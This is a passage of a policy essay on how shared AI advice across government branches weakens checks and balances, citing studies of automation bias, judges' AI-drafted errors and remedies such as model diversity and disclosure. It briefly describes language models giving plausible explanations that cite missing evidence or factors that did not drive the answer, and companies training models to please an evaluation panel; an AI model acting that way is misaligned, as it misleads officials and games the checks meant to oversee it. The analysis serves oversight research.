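Real oppositions would do somewhat better than this, because they want to find fault. An aide whose party has promised to repeal the pesticide law will ask for the best case against it, and may find a study that the government's aides overlooked. But if the system is wrong about the chemistry, it may give her a well-written case about the cost to farmers and never suggest that the pesticide is safer than everyone thinks.

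If one party controls every branch and the branches all rely on the same AI system, officeholders have little motive to look for such a mistake and no separate adviser to point it out. The mistake may stand until a farmer sues or a chemist outside government publishes a different figure.

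## Which protections survive shared AI advice, and what could restore independence?

The farmer's lawsuit would work even if every officeholder believed the same wrong figure, because the farmer brings facts from outside the government. Several other protections also work to some degree when officeholders all reason alike. The protections that weaken most are those that rely on one officeholder noticing what another has missed.

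### Protections that still work

Courts decide only real cases, so the losing side has a reason to look for mistakes. In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate and Julien Neals, issued orders that misquoted state law and attributed fake quotes to defendants. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that both later admitted their staff had used generative AI. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that Wingate's court had posted an early draft that skipped the usual review by several lawyers. The litigants found the errors, and the judges withdrew the orders.

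Publicity also helped, because people had to see the orders to correct them. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked the judges to put the original orders back on the docket to preserve a record (the committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*). Anyone could confirm these errors by looking up a case, but a wrong but plausible reading of a statute is harder to catch, especially if the litigants' lawyers use the same AI system as the judge.

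Delay helps if new information arrives in the meantime. If a pesticide law takes effect a year after it passes, Congress can learn from one more harvest. A week's delay helps very little if everyone spends it rereading the same AI summary.

Staggered terms limit how much one election can change. If a party campaigns on a mistaken AI estimate of the pesticide's harm and wins every Senate race that year, about two-thirds of senators will still have won their seats in earlier campaigns about other things. Fixed terms also protect the occasional dissenter from dismissal, though this protection is now weaker at agencies. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the leaders of expert agencies from removal by the president, as *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* explains.

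Officeholders who answer to different voters keep different values even when their beliefs converge. A senator from a farming state and a representative whose constituents drink from a polluted river can accept the same estimate of a bill's effects and still vote differently.

A duty to give reasons works less reliably, and it protects the public only if somebody checks the reasons. If an agency restricts the pesticide because of a particular study, a chemist can read the study and object. But Nicholas Caputo warns in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that language models can produce plausible explanations that cite missing evidence or factors that didn't determine the answer.

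### Protections that weaken most

Court review, second opinions and oversight hearings all depend on somebody taking a fresh look, which a wrong suggestion can easily prevent. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they thought came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

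If two of the very experienced radiologists rated the same mammogram and were otherwise independent, both would be wrong 3% of the time after a correct suggestion and 30% of the time after a wrong one. A judge who reviews an agency's decision with the agency's AI system is in a similar position. (The experiment may exaggerate the effect, because the first ten suggestions were all correct and probably won the radiologists' trust.)

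AI advice also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants withheld judgment about 35% of the time without advice and 1% of the time with it. Offering money for correct answers raised the 1% only to 7%. This matters for review because the best response to a weak regulation is often to send it back and ask for a better explanation.

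If a committee's aides ask a chatbot to suggest questions for the head of an agency at an oversight hearing, and the agency's staff ask the same chatbot what questions to expect, the agency head will arrive with good answers to nearly all of them. The hearing still puts those answers on the public record, but it is less likely to reveal anything the agency hoped to hide.

### Recording a view before asking

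As a low-effort remedy, officeholders could write down their own views before they consult an AI system. Their notes would preserve doubts they might drop after reading a favorable AI assessment of a measure.

Breast screening provides the largest test of a similar idea. In England two people read each mammogram, and some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two practices using the records of 1,119,191 women. Among women attending their first screening, the second reader agreed with the first reader's decision to order further tests 74.7% of the time when it was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden.

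Hiding the decision therefore made the second reader somewhat more independent, but it had no clear effect on how many cancers the centres found. The centres may have differed in other ways, since first readers also ordered fewer tests where their decisions were hidden. A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite found a larger benefit. Screening detected 83% of cancers when the second reader couldn't see the first decision and 76% when they could, though hiding the decision also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

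In Scottish breast screening, the second person to read a mammogram can choose to look at the first reader's opinion. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 sets of mammograms. They found that second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were, but found no measurable harm to cancer detection. Deferring to a better-qualified colleague can be sensible, but an aide who thinks of Claude as that colleague will add little to its answer.

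Independent reading also produces more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covered 99,013 screenings. Adding a second reader who couldn't see the first reader's decision raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698, but it also caused 530 more false alarms, or more than six for each extra cancer. A second chamber that judges bills independently will likewise object to some good ones.

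The closest trial with a chatbot, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), is less encouraging. In it, 70 American doctors diagnosed difficult cases. Those who answered first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% after. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%. The difference between the two final scores was not statistically significant, but doctors who saw the AI's answer first did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

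The trial also showed that the doctors' answers influenced the chatbot's. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chatbot, which was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the chatbot's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen the doctor's answers. Officeholders should therefore write down their view before consulting the AI, but leave it out of the prompt.

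Recording a view before seeing the AI's advice doesn't prevent people from changing their minds too readily. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made their own assessment gave the AI's advice about half the weight in their final assessment, and more under time pressure. An office would have to keep the initial view and show it to later reviewers, because the final decision may no longer reflect it.

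The doctors who answered first took only about a minute longer per case. The practice may also make AI use more acceptable to the public. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that patients' dislike of AI-assisted diagnosis disappeared when the doctor formed an independent view first.

### Different models for different branches

Each branch could also use a different company's model. Leading models share many but not all of their errors. At the rates that Hossain and colleagues found, an agency's model would make eight errors in a hundred questions, and a court using an equally accurate rival could catch about three of them. The two models would disagree on only about six questions, so it would be practical for the court to check every disagreement.

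The main objection is that a government that requires different AI systems may force someone to use a worse one. Hossain and colleagues also tested small open models, whose errors were almost uncorrelated with those of the leading models (a correlation of 0.07), but these small models were right only 66% of the time. One of them would catch about four of the agency's eight errors and contradict about 30 of its correct answers. A clerk would then have to investigate about 34 disagreements to find four errors, and would probably stop checking.

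On a second test, about the safety of chatbot replies, the leading models lost most of their advantage in accuracy. A majority vote of leading and small models was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the leading models alone. So the effect of variety on accuracy depends on how much better the best models are at the task.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reach a similar conclusion through theory. They reject most objections to using one algorithm everywhere and point out that one algorithm is easier to check for discrimination. But they accept that several algorithms provide better information if the shared one is only as good as each of them. They suggest an ensemble as an alternative, a single system that combines the answers of many algorithms. In their simulations of hiring, the ensemble chose the best candidates, separate algorithms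 came a close second, and one ordinary shared algorithm did worst. They aren't sure that an ensemble would be practical.

An ensemble suits the separation of powers less well than it suits hiring, because somebody has to run it, and an executive that ran one for the whole government would gain a new kind of control over the other branches. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that competition limits the damage from a shared algorithm, since a firm can profit by finding good candidates that its rivals overlook. Courts have no such profit incentive to find what an agency overlooked.

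Each office could instead put its question to several models and compare the answers. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested panels of one, three and five AI advisers on 348 people, who predicted things such as a stranger's income. Three advisers improved accuracy on two of the three tasks, and five did no better than three. When a panel of three unanimously gave the wrong answer, people who had started with the correct answer kept it only 21% to 42% of the time, depending on the task. When one adviser disagreed with the wrong answer, they kept the correct one 60% to 75% of the time.

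A single dissent can therefore help a clerk keep a correct reading of a statute. But the experiment used simple statistical models chosen to vary in their predictions, whereas leading chatbots often make the same mistakes. If Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all misread the statute, a clerk who consults all three may be more likely to give up the right answer than one who consults none.

Separate contracts can also stop providing independence without anyone noticing. For example, if a court had bought CoCounsel to avoid using the same developer as an agency that relied on Claude, CoCounsel's move to Anthropic's models would have defeated that purpose. A contract that requires notice of such changes would help.

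### Opposing briefs

An office with only one model can have one copy make the best case for a regulation and another make the best case against it. The official would read both before asking for a neutral summary. Coan and Surden's experiment suggests that models can do this.

Models also check each other's work better when told to. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) tested AI judges in simulated courts by giving them material from counsel that contained a deliberate error. The judges adopted the error in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but they rarely pointed it out. They corrected it 9% of the time under ordinary instructions and 25% when told they had a duty to check. Claude Opus 5 improved from 53% to 84%, while two of the eight models hardly changed. An official who wants criticism should therefore ask for it explicitly and choose the model carefully.

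If one model writes the briefs for both sides, they may leave out the same fact. An official can reduce this risk by using a different model for each side, as the experiments in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) do. This requires more reading, and the better-written brief may persuade the official even if it is wrong. Courts already receive opposing briefs from the parties, so this remedy would add more in a congressional office or an agency, where often nobody has the job of arguing the other side.

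### Decisions reserved for people

After withdrawing an opinion, Judge Neals banned AI from research and drafting in his chambers. Other judges and law professors think courts have more to gain by embracing the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). A ban preserves human judgment but gives up advice that is often right. It is also hard to enforce. Neals blamed the opinion's errors on an intern whose law school, he said, already prohibited using AI in internships.

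Caputo suggests checking whether officials actually review the AI's recommendations. An agency could track how often each official rejects them and how quickly the official approves the rest. An official who approves 200 benefit decisions in an hour can't be reading them. For the most serious decisions, Caputo would require officials to write out their own reasons.

Reserving a few decisions for officeholders to make without AI advice seems more workable than banning such advice generally. The best candidates are decisions that are hard to undo, such as starting a war.

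### Publicly run models and judges' own choices

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that governments should use AI to spread power instead of concentrating it. They are open to independent judges choosing their own AI tools but worry about one company's product dominating the judiciary. If a thousand judges choose separately, no official can impose one model on all of them. But the judges may still converge on one product, because they will all hear that it is the best.

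A publicly run model would reduce the government's dependence on companies. Caputo thinks this may be necessary for core functions of government. Schneier and Sanders cite France, where the government built a model to help Parliament deal with amendments. This arrangement is awkward for the separation of powers, because the executive built a tool for the body that is supposed to check it. A legislature that wants independence would have to run its own model and pay for staff who can maintain and test it. If the public model fell behind commercial ones, it would also bring back the problem of using a worse system.

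### Disclosure and administrative law

Disclosure makes the other remedies easier to use. If an agency discloses which model, version and prompts it used for a regulation, a judge's clerk can choose a different model, and a litigant can test whether a small change in the wording of the prompts reverses the answer.

American law may already require some of this. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside "arbitrary" and "capricious" agency decisions, and courts have long required agencies to explain the assumptions behind the mathematical models they use. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis argue that, by the same logic, an agency that relies on a language model should have to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the answers, and why it considers them reliable.

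Ascher and Lewis also think that people at the agency must themselves deliberate and consider the public's comments. DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, proposed giving a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal to repeal a regulation. Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency that merely approved the AI's choice in this way would be abdicating its duty. They call their analysis provisional and their standards a minimum.

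Caputo would go further and require a file on every AI system that an agency relies on for regulations or individual decisions. The file would cover the system's purpose, data, test results and changes. If an update substantially altered decisions, the agency would have to announce and explain it. For example, applicants for disability benefits would need to know if a system that assesses claims started to rely on medical evidence instead of work history.

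In return, courts would presume that the technical parts of an agency's decision were reasonable if the system had passed a proper audit, though challengers could still point to specific flaws. This presumption is realistic about what judges can evaluate, but a court would then rely on auditors for part of its second opinion. If the auditors used the agency's AI system to do the audit, the court might get no second opinion on that part.

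More disclosure also means more paperwork. Caputo describes a recent air-quality rule that took three years and 700,000 comments to change one number, and concedes that the proposal will fail if audit costs rise as fast as the systems' complexity. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't bind Congress or the courts. Schneier and Sanders point out that a judge may have no obligation to disclose AI use. An agency's lawyers might therefore never learn that the judge had consulted the model they used.

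### Scoring models against the public

Frazier and Reddie propose choosing government models by how closely they reason like the public. A panel of randomly chosen citizens would study the facts and arguments in a hypothetical case, such as whether to declare war, then give a decision and reasons. Models would get the same material. When buying AI systems for that kind of work, the government would favor the model whose decisions and reasons came closest to the panel's.

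The cases would stay secret until the test so companies couldn't train their models on the answers. On subjects that divide the public by party, such as abortion, the test would instead measure whether a model could represent each side fairly. For technical subjects, experts would prepare the facts, and the citizens would still make the judgment.

Frazier and Reddie warn that their proposal could make policy more uniform. Officials may absorb the reasoning of the model they use, and the test would favour models that already reason like most people. Companies might also train models to please the panel instead of reasoning well. The proposal allows different models in different fields, so police and judges might use different ones. But each model would have been chosen for reasoning like the public, and Hamilton wanted the veto partly as a defence against passions that the public and the legislature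 share.

A president who wanted more favourable models could try to control the commission that ran the tests. Frazier and Reddie would give its members staggered six-year terms, limit either party to a bare majority of the seats, and allow dismissal only for cause. They take these rules from the US Sentencing Commission, which belongs to the judicial branch. Their own commission would sit inside the Commerce Department's AI centre, so after the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling a president could probably dismiss its members at will. Congress could move the commission to the judicial branch, but then a body within that branch would influence which models the executive uses.
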